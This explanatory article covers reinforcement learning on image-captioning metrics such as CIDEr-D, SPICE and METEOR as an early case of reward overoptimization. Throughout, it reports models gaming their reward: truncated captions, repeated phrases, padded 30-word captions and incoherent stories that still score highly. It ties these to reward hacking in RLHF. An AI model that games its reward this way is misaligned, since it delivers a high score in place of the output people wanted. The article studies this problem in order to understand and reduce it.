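# What reinforcement learning on captioning metrics reveals about reward overoptimization

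## How is a captioning model trained to maximise a score?

An image captioning model takes a picture and describes it in a sentence of ordinary language, written one word at a time. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* that such models can help people search a photo collection by text or make pictures accessible to blind users.

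From 2015 on, researchers trained captioning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces a caption, receives a number that grades it (the reward), and is adjusted to favour captions that score higher. The reward was one of the automatic scores already used to grade captions, and those scores rose. But many of the captions developed faults, such as sentences that stop at "with a", repeated phrases, bland wording, and mentions of objects that are not in the picture. Researchers who train large language models now worry about the same gap between a rising score and what people want, which they call reward overoptimization. Captioning is an early case, and it is unusually easy to inspect because the reward was a formula that anyone could read.

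### The task and the data

The most widely used collection of captioned pictures is Microsoft COCO, which contains photographs from Flickr of common objects in their usual surroundings. According to *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the captions, five for each picture. Their instructions were to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words and to leave out unimportant details, proper names, and guesses about the past or future. The result is a large set of short, plain sentences such as "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building."

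COCO has 82,783 training images, 40,504 validation images and 40,775 test images. The organisers keep the test captions private on an evaluation server. For everyday experiments, most researchers pool the training and validation images and use Andrej Karpathy's division of them, according to the survey *From Show to Tell* (2021). This "Karpathy split" has 113,287 images for training, with about five human captions each, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

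A typical captioning model of 2015 or 2016 had two parts. An image network turned the picture into a list of numbers. A language network took those numbers, together with the words written so far, and produced a probability for every word in a vocabulary of roughly 10,000. The vocabulary included an end-of-sequence marker, which the model used to end its caption. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step. Beam search is slower because it keeps several partial captions at each step, and it returns the most probable complete one. Transformers later replaced the older language networks, but the training methods below work for either.

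### How a formula grades a caption

Asking people to judge captions is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly rely on formulas. A formula computes a score by comparing the model's caption (the candidate) with human captions for the same picture (the references), without using the picture itself.

Most of these formulas count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures what share of the candidate's n-grams also occur in a reference, for runs of one to four words, and lowers the score for captions that are too short. ROUGE comes from text summarisation and puts more weight on how much of the reference appears in the candidate. The variant used for captions, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both sentences contain in the same order. METEOR matches individual words between the two sentences, counts stems, synonyms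 and paraphrases as matches, and lowers the score when the matching words are scattered.

Counting n-grams can overstate or understate how similar two captions are in meaning, as *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) shows with examples from COCO. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" describe quite different pictures, but they score as similar because they share the phrase "standing on top of a". "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it" describe the same picture but score as dissimilar.

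Anderson and colleagues' own score, SPICE, compares facts instead of wording. A parser turns the candidate and the references into lists of facts, such as that there is a girl, that the girl is young and that the girl is on top of a court. SPICE is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of the candidate's facts that the references support and the share of the references' facts that the candidate covers. Grammar has little effect on the score. They warned that a system could game SPICE by producing objects, attributes and relations with no regard for syntax.

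The score that matters most for this history is CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed specifically for captions. Its first ingredient is a weight for each n-gram. Write $h_k(s)$ for the number of times n-gram $k$ occurs in sentence $s$, and $|I|$ for the number of images in the dataset. Then

$$g_k(s)=\frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)}\;\log\frac{|I|}{\text{number of images with } k \text{ in at least one reference}}$$

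The fraction on the left is the n-gram's share of the sentence, and the logarithm weights it by rarity. An n-gram that occurs in the references of every image has weight zero, and one that occurs for one image in a thousand has about ten times the weight of one that occurs for half the images. This weighting is meant to stop a caption from earning credit for phrases that fit any picture.

The weights for n-grams of length $n$ in a sentence form a vector, $g^n(s)$. Plain CIDEr takes the cosine similarity between the candidate's vector and each reference's vector. This similarity falls when the candidate omits n-grams that the reference contains or adds n-grams that it lacks. CIDEr averages the similarity over the references, and then over $n$ from 1 to 4, with the longer n-grams included to capture grammar.

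Vedantam and colleagues expected that people would one day optimise their score, and proposed a sturdier version, CIDEr-D. This is the version that captioning researchers usually put into the reward. For a candidate $c$ and references $s_1,\dots,s_m$ it reads

$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n=\frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\frac{\min\!\big(g^n(c),\,g^n(s_j)\big)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

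where $l$ is the length in words and $\sigma=6$. The final score is again the average over $n$ from 1 to 4.

Plain CIDEr sometimes gave higher scores to long sentences that repeated the model's highest-confidence words. The exponential term in CIDEr-D therefore lowers the score as the candidate's length departs from the reference's. A difference of one word reduces it by about 1%, six words by 39%, and twelve words by 86%. A system could still reach the right length by repeating high-confidence words, so the minimum in the numerator clips the credit for repetition. If a candidate contains "dog" three times and the reference contains it once, only one use gets credit. CIDEr also treated "fish", "fishes" and "fishing" as the same word, but CIDEr-D treats them as different words so that only the correct form counts. None of these changes deals with how a caption ends, and whether the reward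 counts the end-of-sequence marker as a word later turned out to matter a great deal.

The metric would give a score of 10 to a candidate identical to every reference, but people describe the same picture so differently that Chen and colleagues measured only 0.854 for a human caption against five others. Captioning papers usually multiply scores by 100, so they would report this as 85.4.

To test how well CIDEr matches human judgment, Vedantam and colleagues showed people two candidate sentences and asked which was more like a given reference. With 24 references for each photograph, CIDEr picked the same winner as the human majority in 82% of pairs, compared with 90% for a separate set of human judgments. That agreement was respectable, but it measured similarity to what most people write, and the paper notes that what people like often differs from what is human-like. The test sentences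 also came from people and from five older systems that nobody had tuned to CIDEr, so the result doesn't show whether the agreement would hold once models trained on the score.

### Cross-entropy training and two complaints against it

The ordinary way to train a captioning model is supervised. For a human caption $w^*_1,\dots,w^*_T$, the training program adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

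$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\big(w^*_t \mid w^*_1,\dots,w^*_{t-1},\text{image}\big).$$

The model receives the picture and the first few words of a person's caption, and training raises the probability it assigns to the next word in that caption.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato et al., 2015) raised two objections to this training method. The first is that the model learns to predict each word from the preceding words of a human caption, but at test time it has to predict from words it generated itself. Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch exposure bias. One odd word puts the model in a position that never came up in training, which makes the next word more likely to be odd too, so errors accumulate.

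An earlier method partly solved this problem by feeding the model some of its own words during training. But it left the targets unchanged, which creates a new problem that Ranzato and colleagues illustrate with the sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk" so far, the next target is still the fifth word of the human sentence, so training pushes the model to write "walk" a second time.

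Their other complaint was that researchers grade finished captions with metrics such as BLEU or CIDEr, not cross-entropy. Ordinary neural network training cannot optimise these metrics directly because it needs derivatives, which measure how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. A BLEU score depends on which words the program picks, and words are discrete. A slight change to a parameter usually leaves the caption and its score unchanged, while a larger change can replace a word and make the score jump, so the score gives training no useful derivative.

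### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning gets around the missing slope by working with the probability of each caption, which changes smoothly even though the caption itself changes in jumps. In reinforcement learning terms, the captioning model is a policy, each action is the choice of the next word, and the reward $r(w)$ arrives once, when the caption $w$ is complete.

The aim is to maximise the expected reward, which is the average score of captions that the model samples at random according to its own probabilities:

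$$J(\theta)=\sum_w p_\theta(w)\,r(w).$$

Take the gradient with respect to $\theta$. The score of a given caption does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities have to be differentiated:

$$\nabla J=\sum_w r(w)\,\nabla p_\theta(w).$$

Nobody can add up this sum over every possible caption. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla p_\theta(w)=p_\theta(w)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(w)$, and substituting that turns the sum back into an average over captions that the model itself produces:

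$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p_\theta}\big[\,r(w)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(w)\,\big].$$

REINFORCE uses sampled captions to estimate how to increase the model's average score. It samples a caption from the model, scores it, and raises the caption's log-probability in proportion to the score. That log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the caption's words, which backpropagation can differentiate. The score doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can be BLEU, CIDEr, or any other metric that returns a number.

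The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Captioning scores are positive, so every sample pushes its own probability up, good captions and bad ones alike, and the good ones win only because they push a little harder. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. This leaves the average alone for any $b$ that does not depend on the sampled caption, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log p_\theta(w)\big]=b\sum_w\nabla p_\theta(w)=b\,\nabla\sum_w p_\theta(w)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

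The probabilities of all captions add up to one whatever the parameters are, so their gradients cancel.

A toy case shows how subtracting a baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a model has a single parameter $z$, the log-odds of writing caption A, which scores 1.10, over caption B, which scores 0.70. At the start the two are equally likely, and the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is +½ for A and −½ for B. With no baseline, a sample of A gives the estimate 1.10 × ½ = 0.55, and a sample of B gives 0.70 × (−½) = −0.35. These average to the true gradient, 0.10, which is positive because A is better, but each sample of B pushes $z$ in the wrong direction. With a baseline of 0.90, a sample of A gives 0.20 × ½ = 0.10 and a sample of B gives −0.20 × (−½) = 0.10, so every sample gives the true gradient. With real captions, a baseline near the typical reward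 also reduces the noise but does not eliminate it.

### MIXER, the first attempt

Ranzato and colleagues brought REINFORCE to captioning, along with translation and summarisation. They could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time when they started from a model with random parameters. Such a model chooses from some 10,000 words at each of ten or more steps, so it almost never produces a sentence worth reinforcing.

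Their method, MIXER, starts with a model already trained with cross-entropy and gradually switches it to reinforcement learning. At first, the cross-entropy loss covers all but the last two or three words of each caption, and the model samples those last words itself and is rewarded for the result. After some passes through the data, the sampled part grows by another two or three words, and this repeats until it covers the whole caption. For the baseline, MIXER trains a small extra predictor that estimates the future reward from the language network's internal state.

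On COCO, MIXER raised BLEU-4 (the usual BLEU, with n-grams of up to four words) from 27.8 to 29.16. The gains in translation and summarisation were larger, around three points. In the summarisation experiment, a model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the plain cross-entropy model's 8.16, while a model trained on BLEU scored 9.32. Ranzato and colleagues took this as evidence for optimising whichever score one will report. It can equally be read as evidence that a higher score need not mean a better summary, since two measures of summary quality moved in opposite directions.

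Liu and colleagues got poor results when they tried MIXER on other scores. They found it very sensitive to the learning rate and to the schedule for phasing in reinforcement learning.

### Self-critical sequence training

The method that stuck was simpler. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, kept REINFORCE and the cross-entropy start but did away with the extra predictor. Their baseline is the score of the caption that the model would have written anyway. They called the method self-critical sequence training, or SCST. For each training image it runs as follows:

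1. The model writes a caption by greedy decoding, $\hat{w}$, and the program scores it against the human captions.
2. The model writes another caption, $w^s$, this time drawing each word at random according to its probabilities. The program scores that one too.
3. The program subtracts the greedy caption's score from the sample's score. The difference, $r(w^s)-r(\hat{w})$, is called the advantage.
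4. If the advantage is positive, an update raises the probability of every word in the sampled caption. If it is negative, the update lowers them.

The greedy caption does not depend on the sampled words, so the proof above applies to it and the gradient is still correct on average.

Here is one update with numbers. Suppose the greedy caption for a picture scores 0.90 on CIDEr-D, and the model samples two captions, which score 1.10 and 0.70. (Rennie and colleagues drew one sample per training example; two make the arithmetic easier to follow.) The advantages are +0.20 and −0.20. Just before the model turns its preferences into probabilities, each word in the vocabulary has a raw value, its logit. For a word $v$ at step $t$, the SCST update moves the logit in proportion to

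$$\big(r(w^s)-r(\hat{w})\big)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v=w^s_t]-p_\theta(v)\big),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for the word that the model actually sampled and 0 for all others.

Suppose that at one step in the better caption the model drew "frisbee", which had probability 0.30, while "ball" had 0.50 and all other words together had 0.20. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the logit of "frisbee" rises by 0.20 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.14, the logit of "ball" falls by 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, and the logits of the other words fall by a total of 0.04. In the worse caption the signs are reversed, so the words the model drew become less likely and the alternatives more likely.

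If both samples begin with "a dog", their pushes on those two words cancel, which is right because the shared opening cannot explain the difference in score. After the captions diverge, though, every word of the better one receives the same +0.20, including articles and prepositions, even if only "frisbee" raised the score. To assign credit more precisely, Liu and colleagues had the model finish each partial caption several times and used the average score as the value of the latest word. Rennie and colleagues tested word-by-word variants of their own baseline and found no significant further gain on COCO.

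Using the greedy caption as the baseline takes only one extra pass through the language network and avoids training a second network. It also ties training to how the model is used, because training raises a sampled caption's probability only if that caption scores higher than the one the model would currently produce at test time. Rennie and colleagues measured lower gradient variance with the greedy baseline than with a learned one over most of training. The exception was the first epoch (one pass through the data), because most samples then scored well below the greedy caption.

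The choice of baseline affected the final score, but less than the switch to reinforcement learning did. In one comparison on a simple model, cross-entropy training reached a CIDEr of 90.9 on the Karpathy test images. MIXER-style reinforcement learning reached 101.9 with no baseline and 104.9 with MIXER's learned baseline, while SCST reached 106.3. Optimising the score without a baseline therefore accounted for 11.0 of the 15.4 points gained, and the refinements added the rest. On the official COCO server, an ensemble of four larger SCST models raised the best result from 104.9 to 114.7.

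This made SCST the default. Seven years later, *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token* (Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi, 2023) described the standard practice as cross-entropy training followed by SCST on CIDEr-D. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later related method, compares each sample with other samples for the same input instead of with the greedy caption.

### When the score stands in for quality

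CIDEr-D is a proxy reward, a measurable score that tends to go along with what people want, which is a true, readable, useful description. Liu and colleagues set out two conditions that a captioning score should meet: captions that people consider good should score high, and captions that score high should be ones that people consider good. Researchers usually validate a score by checking that it ranks existing captions roughly as people do, which mostly tests the first condition. Reinforcement learning depends on the second, because it searches for any captions that score high, including sentences that no person or earlier system would have written.

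Reward overoptimization happens when training on the proxy continues past the point where it helps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it as a regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. True quality typically rises with the proxy for a while, levels off, and then falls as the proxy keeps climbing. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

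The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. A captioning model that overfits scores well on the training images and badly on new ones, so evaluating it on the 5,000 test images will reveal the problem. But a model that overoptimizes CIDEr-D can improve its score on new images too. Holding back test images doesn't prevent this, because the flaw is in the metric.

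Reward hacking is the narrower idea of raising the proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task better. The captioning literature called this gaming, a word Chen and colleagues used in 2015 for sentences that score highly but that people judge poor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) instead treats the overoptimization of learned rewards as a special case of reward hacking, and Aouad and colleagues use the two terms almost interchangeably. The distinction is still useful. Ending a caption at "with a" because the fragment earns points is a hack, but a model may also be overoptimized without any single identifiable trick, as when its captions slowly turn bland while the score rises.

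In language models the proxy is usually not a formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, learns the reward from people's choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train models that summarise posts from the website Reddit. They started from a model that could already summarise after supervised training, showed people pairs of summaries of the same post, and asked which was better. They released nearly 65,000 such comparisons. From the comparisons they trained a reward model, a neural network that gives every summary a number, such that the difference between two numbers predicts which summary a person would pick. Reinforcement learning then trained the summariser (the policy) to earn a high number, with one deduction:

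$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, $\pi$ the current policy, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the model it started from, and $\beta$ a constant that scales the deduction. If the current policy gives a summary ten times the probability that the starting model gave it, the deduction is about 2.3β. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The whole deduction is called the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use it to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single type of output and to keep the summaries close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

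Stiennon and colleagues' method clearly resembles SCST. In both, a model first goes through supervised training, then samples whole texts, receives one score for each, and adjusts its word probabilities according to how that score compares with an expected score. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO, which is more elaborate but belongs to the same policy gradient family, and they cite the earlier work on BLEU and ROUGE as related.

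The main difference is that a captioning metric is a formula, while a reward model is learned from human judgments. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) explains that reinforcement learning could directly optimise a reward function that defined the task, but where human judgment defines the task, the reward has to be learned by asking people. Captioning researchers proceeded as if a formula defined the task. The formula stayed fixed throughout training and needed human captions for every training image, and anyone could work out by hand which n-grams had produced a high score. A reward model can score an output that has no human reference, but its mistakes depend on which comparisons it learned from and are hard to trace among millions or billions of parameters.

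SCST also had no KL penalty, and its objective contained only the score. The cross-entropy start and a low learning rate, which Rennie and colleagues set at a tenth of the earlier one, kept the captions near human language. Lambert notes that KL penalties are now becoming less common as language models train more on tasks with checkable answers, and that many such projects don't use them at all.

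## Did higher scores mean better captions?

The early gains were real. When Rennie and colleagues raised the best CIDEr score on the COCO server from 104.9 to 114.7, three metrics they had not trained on also rose: BLEU-4 from 34.3 to 35.2, ROUGE-L from 55.2 to 56.3 and METEOR from 26.6 to 27.0. Exploiting a quirk in CIDEr alone would probably not have raised the other three. Still, all four metrics match words against the same human references, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measures would be.

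Some captions also clearly improved. For a photograph of a boat in an unusual place, the top caption from a supervised ensemble was "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it". After SCST, the same kind of ensemble wrote "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". Weaker models, which work from a single summary of the picture and cannot focus on parts of it, did not mention the boat before or after SCST. Their top caption went from "a couple of bikes parked next to each other" to "a statue of a man on a bike with a building".

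SCST also made the models assign much higher probabilities to the words in their captions, including when those words were wrong. According to the log-probabilities that Rennie and colleagues print beside these captions, the typical probability of each word in the top caption rose from 0.29 to 0.82 for the ensemble that mentioned the boat, and from 0.37 to 0.69 for the one that mentioned a statue.

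### Training on one metric at a time

Rennie and colleagues also trained a simple model on each of the four metrics separately. All four runs started from the supervised model in the first row, and the scores are for captions of the Karpathy test images.

| Training objective | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 24.1 | 52.3 | 28.6 | 90.9 |
| METEOR | 25.9 | 51.3 | 25.3 | 80.5 |
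| ROUGE-L | 24.5 | 55.4 | 31.6 | 97.7 |
| BLEU | 24.6 | 53.9 | 33.2 | 94.4 |
| CIDEr | 25.5 | 54.3 | 31.9 | 106.3 |

Each model scored highest on the metric it was trained on. Training on CIDEr also raised every other score considerably. Rennie and colleagues tried rewards that combined several metrics, but none did better overall, so they focused on CIDEr.

Training on METEOR, by contrast, raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5, and BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L also fell below the supervised model's scores. The CIDEr-trained model had already reached 25.5 on METEOR, so the METEOR-trained model scored 0.4 points higher than it on METEOR and 25.8 points lower on CIDEr.

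The way METEOR weighs its two ingredients may explain this. Precision, $P$, is the share of the candidate that matches the reference, and recall, $R$, is the share of the reference that the candidate covers. According to *ACES* (2024), a paper on evaluating audio captions, METEOR gives recall nine times the weight of precision. Before the deduction for scattered matches, that makes the score

$$F=\frac{10\,PR}{R+9P}.$$

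A terse caption with precision 0.9 and recall 0.5 scores 0.52, while a padded one with precision 0.5 and recall 0.9 scores 0.83. A model can therefore raise its score by adding words that might match, even if many of them don't.

### The trouble with SPICE

That table includes no human ratings of the captions, and there was already reason to doubt that higher scores meant better captions. Liu and colleagues point out that human captions scored lower on the usual metrics than the systems that won the 2015 COCO challenge, although people were still much better at the task. Even before any reinforcement learning, their own supervised model scored 94.7 on CIDEr-D on the COCO server, higher than the 85.4 the organisers had measured for a human caption.

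SPICE, which compares facts instead of wording, was the exception. It ranked human captions above the COCO entries and agreed well with human ratings, so Liu and colleagues tried it as a reward.

The SPICE-trained model produced rambling, repetitive captions. For an image of a red and yellow fire truck, it began with "a red double decker bus on a city street" and then mentioned a bus three more times. For an image of a man looking through a book, it mentioned a laptop on a table three times. All four of the model's captions in the paper are exactly 30 words long, which is where the program cut captions off, so the model apparently had not ended any of them itself.

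Liu and colleagues blame SPICE's failure to measure grammar, a limitation its inventors had warned about. Ignoring grammar would not by itself make captions long, but the way the F-score is calculated can. Suppose the five references for a picture contain 20 facts between them. A short caption that states four facts and gets three right has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.15, for an F-score of 0.25. A long one that states ten facts and gets six right has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.30, for an F-score of 0.40. One sentence can cover only a small part of what five people wrote, so recall is low, and adding facts can raise the score even if some are wrong. Repetition doesn't lower the score, because SPICE counts a fact once however often the caption states it.

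SPICE met the first of their two criteria, that good captions score high, but not the second, that high-scoring captions are good. Two hypothetical metrics show why only the second criterion prevents a model from exploiting the metric it is trained on. A metric that gives full marks to every caption meets the first criterion, but it is worthless as a reward because gibberish scores as well as a good caption. A metric that gives high marks only to good captions of fewer than ten words fails the first criterion, and it would rank existing systems unfairly because it undervalues good long captions. But a model trained on it would write good short captions, because no bad caption scores high.

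### What the raters preferred

Liu and colleagues proposed adding CIDEr to SPICE with equal weight, and called the sum SPIDEr. A rambling caption can still raise its SPICE score by including more facts, but it also accumulates n-grams that appear in no reference, which lower its CIDEr score. They argue that SPIDEr automatically meets the first criterion because both of its parts do, but they had to ask people whether it meets the second.

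For comparison, they trained the same model on a mix of the standard metrics (BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE), weighted so that each had about the same magnitude. On the COCO server, this model beat the SPIDEr model on all of those metrics, scoring 101.3 against 100.0 on CIDEr-D, 33.2 against 32.2 on BLEU-4 and 25.7 against 25.1 on METEOR. For the fire truck image, though, it wrote "a red bus driving down a city street", while the SPIDEr model wrote "a red fire truck is on a city street".

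The rating study used 492 images drawn at random from the COCO test set. Three raters experienced in judging captions graded each caption as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority grade counted. Liu and colleagues wanted above all to avoid embarrassing errors, so they reported the share of captions that were not bad. To find a realistic ceiling, they first had raters grade 505 human captions from COCO, of which 87% were not bad. Some of the rest contained real mistakes, such as "a blue and white truck with pants in it's flat bed".

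Raters found 38% of the supervised model's captions acceptable. Both models trained by reinforcement learning did significantly better, and SPIDEr beat the standard mix by 4 percentage points (p = 0.014 in a sign test). Compared with the supervised model, the standard mix moved captions from bad to okay and good, and SPIDEr moved more of them to excellent. *ACES* gives SPIDEr's gain over the supervised model as 10.56%. If that means percentage points, raters found a little under half of SPIDEr's captions acceptable.

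So people preferred the captions from reinforcement learning, but not the ones with the highest scores. The evidence for both points is good but incomplete. SPIDEr adds SPICE to the standard mix and drops BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE, and the study doesn't show which change helped. Human ratings of a model trained on CIDEr alone would have settled that, and would also have tested the reward that most of the field went on to use. Liu and colleagues had trained such a model but did not have people rate its captions.

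The study is much better evidence about accuracy than about fluency, because none of its four grade definitions includes grammar. An excellent caption "correctly, specifically and completely" describes the main content of the picture, and a bad one misses it or contains obviously invented objects. A caption that named the right objects and then broke off mid-phrase could have earned a good grade.

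### Google's translation test

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, also from 2016, offers a cleaner comparison because it includes human ratings from immediately before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a large model on pairs of human translations until it stopped improving, then trained it further with policy gradients.

The reward was a stand-in for BLEU, which works poorly on single sentences. Counting all runs of one to four words, the reward was the smaller of two shares, the share of the output's runs that occur in the human translation and the share of the human translation's runs that occur in the output. The baseline was the average reward of 15 sampled translations. The training objective also kept a small cross-entropy term, which SCST does not have.

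Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of an ensemble of eight English-to-French translation models from 40.35 to 41.16, the best result reported at the time. Raters fluent in both languages then compared translations of 500 sentences side by side, scoring them from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| System | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
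| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

Between the first two rows, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59. At that rate, the 0.81-point BLEU gain from reinforcement learning should have raised the rating by about 0.14, but the rating fell by 0.02. BLEU and the rating rose together when the architecture improved, but training directly on BLEU raised the score without improving the rating.

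*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* offers three possible reasons: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU may have been too slight for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match what raters value. The experiment can't distinguish between them. The translations showed no sign of getting worse either, so this looks like the part of an overoptimization curve where quality levels off rather than the part where it falls. Because of this result, Google doubted that reinforcement learning improved anything except BLEU and left it out of its experiments on production data.

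### Nonsense stories with high METEOR

In both COCO captioning and translation, the references for one input are fairly similar. *No Metrics Are Perfect* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tried the same rewards on visual storytelling, where the references vary more. A model sees five photographs from an album and writes a short story about them, usually one sentence per picture. Each album comes with five human stories, which can differ in plot, mood and characters.

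They trained a storytelling model on each of the four metrics, starting from a supervised one.

| Training objective | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 34.8 | 29.7 | 13.7 | 8.7 |
| METEOR | 40.2 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU | 34.6 | 29.0 | 13.9 | 8.9 |
| CIDEr | 34.9 | 29.7 | 13.8 | 8.1 |

The METEOR model wrote incoherent stories despite a METEOR score of 40.2, which would have looked excellent if reported alone. One story begins "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and later reads "The and it were to be the". The ROUGE model was even worse, repeating "we the was a . and to the" four times. Training had pushed both models toward small, common words, which match something in almost any story.

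Anyone who checked the other metrics would have seen scores collapse, but not on all of them. The METEOR model had the highest BLEU-1 score of any model, at 68.1 against 62.3 for the supervised model, because BLEU-1 counts single words. Checking a second metric therefore helps to detect reward hacking only if that metric doesn't share the first one's flaw.

Training on CIDEr had improved every metric on COCO, but here it lowered CIDEr itself, from 8.7 to 8.1. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the references, which share so little wording that many sensible stories score almost nothing. They quote a coherent story about a restaurant meal that gets zero on BLEU-3. When nearly every sample scores close to zero, the differences between samples are mostly luck and give the policy gradient little useful signal. CIDEr therefore worked well on COCO partly because the dataset's instructions led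 people to write short, plain, similar sentences.

Their alternative was to learn the reward. A small neural network reads one sentence of a story together with its photograph and returns a number. Training alternates between this network and the storyteller. The network learns to give higher numbers to human stories and lower ones to the storyteller's current output, and the storyteller then learns by policy gradient to earn higher numbers. For a story $W$, the quantity that multiplies the gradient is

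$$R_\theta(W)-\log\pi(W)-b,$$

where $R_\theta$ is the network's reward, $\pi$ the storyteller's probability for the story and $b$ a baseline. The middle term favours stories that the storyteller currently finds improbable, which works against settling on one stock phrase. The moving target matters as well. With METEOR, a string of "to be the" earns points for ever. With a learned adversary, the string turns up among the machine examples at the next update, and its reward should fall.

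Training on the learned reward barely changed scores on the old metrics, but people saw a large difference in the stories. METEOR rose from 34.8 to 35.0 and CIDEr from 8.7 to 9.4, while ROUGE-L dropped slightly. Wang and colleagues took 150 stories, showed each one alongside a human story to five Mechanical Turk workers, and asked which a person had written. Workers chose the machine's story 38.4% of the time when the model was trained on the learned reward, compared with 22.4% for the supervised model and 13.8% for the model trained on CIDEr. In direct comparisons with the supervised model, workers found the learned-reward model's stories more expressive in 66.1% of cases and less expressive in 18.8%.

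An ordinary adversarial network, which also trains a generator against a judge but with a different formula, reached 34.3% on the same test. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a judge that learns from human stories, and less from the particular formula. The CIDEr model reached 13.8%. Its automatic scores were nearly the same as the supervised model's, but people found its stories much easier to spot as machine-written.

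### A fluency penalty for audio captions

SPIDEr was also used in audio captioning, where a model describes a sound recording instead of a picture. DCASE, a recurring challenge on recognising and describing sounds, ranked its 2021 audio captioning entries by SPIDEr. The 2023 rules, in DCASE's *Automated Audio Captioning* (2023), rank entries by SPIDEr-FL, which lowers a caption's score when a detector trained on audio captions finds a fluency error. The rules do not give a reason for the change, but it may have been meant to discourage the errors the detector targets, which *ACES* lists as incomplete sentences and repeated or missing words.

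Reinforcement learning on CIDEr produces these faults, and the connection is clear in the 2023 DCASE results. Only three of the 29 entries had used reinforcement learning, all from one team at Hanyang University in Seoul. By plain SPIDEr they would have come first, second and third, with 0.344, 0.335 and 0.330. The penalty cut their scores to 0.315, 0.231 and 0.229, and they finished 4th, 26th and 27th. All but one of the supervised entries lost 0.011 or less.

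*Improving Automated Audio Captioning Fluency Through Data Augmentation and Ensemble Selection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of using SCST with CIDEr as the reward. One caption from the highest-scoring single model was "a fishing line is being wound up and a keys in". SPIDEr gave little protection against such errors, because it averages CIDEr and SPICE, and CIDEr scores are much larger. In the team's best entry, CIDEr was 0.539 and SPICE was 0.149, so nearly four fifths of the score came from the metric used as the reward, and the rest came from SPICE, which is barely affected by grammar.

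The penalty divides the score of any caption with a detected error by ten. If faulty captions would otherwise have scored about as well as the rest, the share of them, $f$, follows from

$$\text{SPIDEr-FL}\approx\text{SPIDEr}\times(1-0.9f).$$

Applied to the scores that Kim and colleagues report, this gives a rough idea of how common the faults were.

| Model | SPIDEr | SPIDEr-FL | Implied share of faulty captions |
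|---|---|---|---|
| Best supervised model | 0.310 | 0.306 | 1% |
| Same recipe plus SCST | 0.335 | 0.226 | 36% |
| SCST with a learning rate 50 times higher | 0.320 | 0.154 | 58% |
| Four supervised models combined | 0.308 | 0.305 | 1% |
| Four supervised models and one SCST model combined | 0.341 | 0.332 | 3% |

SCST raised SPIDEr by 8% but broke about a third of the captions. The run with a higher learning rate and slightly different training data scored lower on SPIDEr and broke more captions.

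The combination in the last row, one SCST model with four supervised ones, kept the whole gain in SPIDEr and almost none of the faults. For the same recording, it wrote "a fishing reel is being wound up and a bell is ringing". If the higher score had come only from broken sentences, fixing them should have removed the gain, so at least some of what the SCST model had learned was apparently useful.

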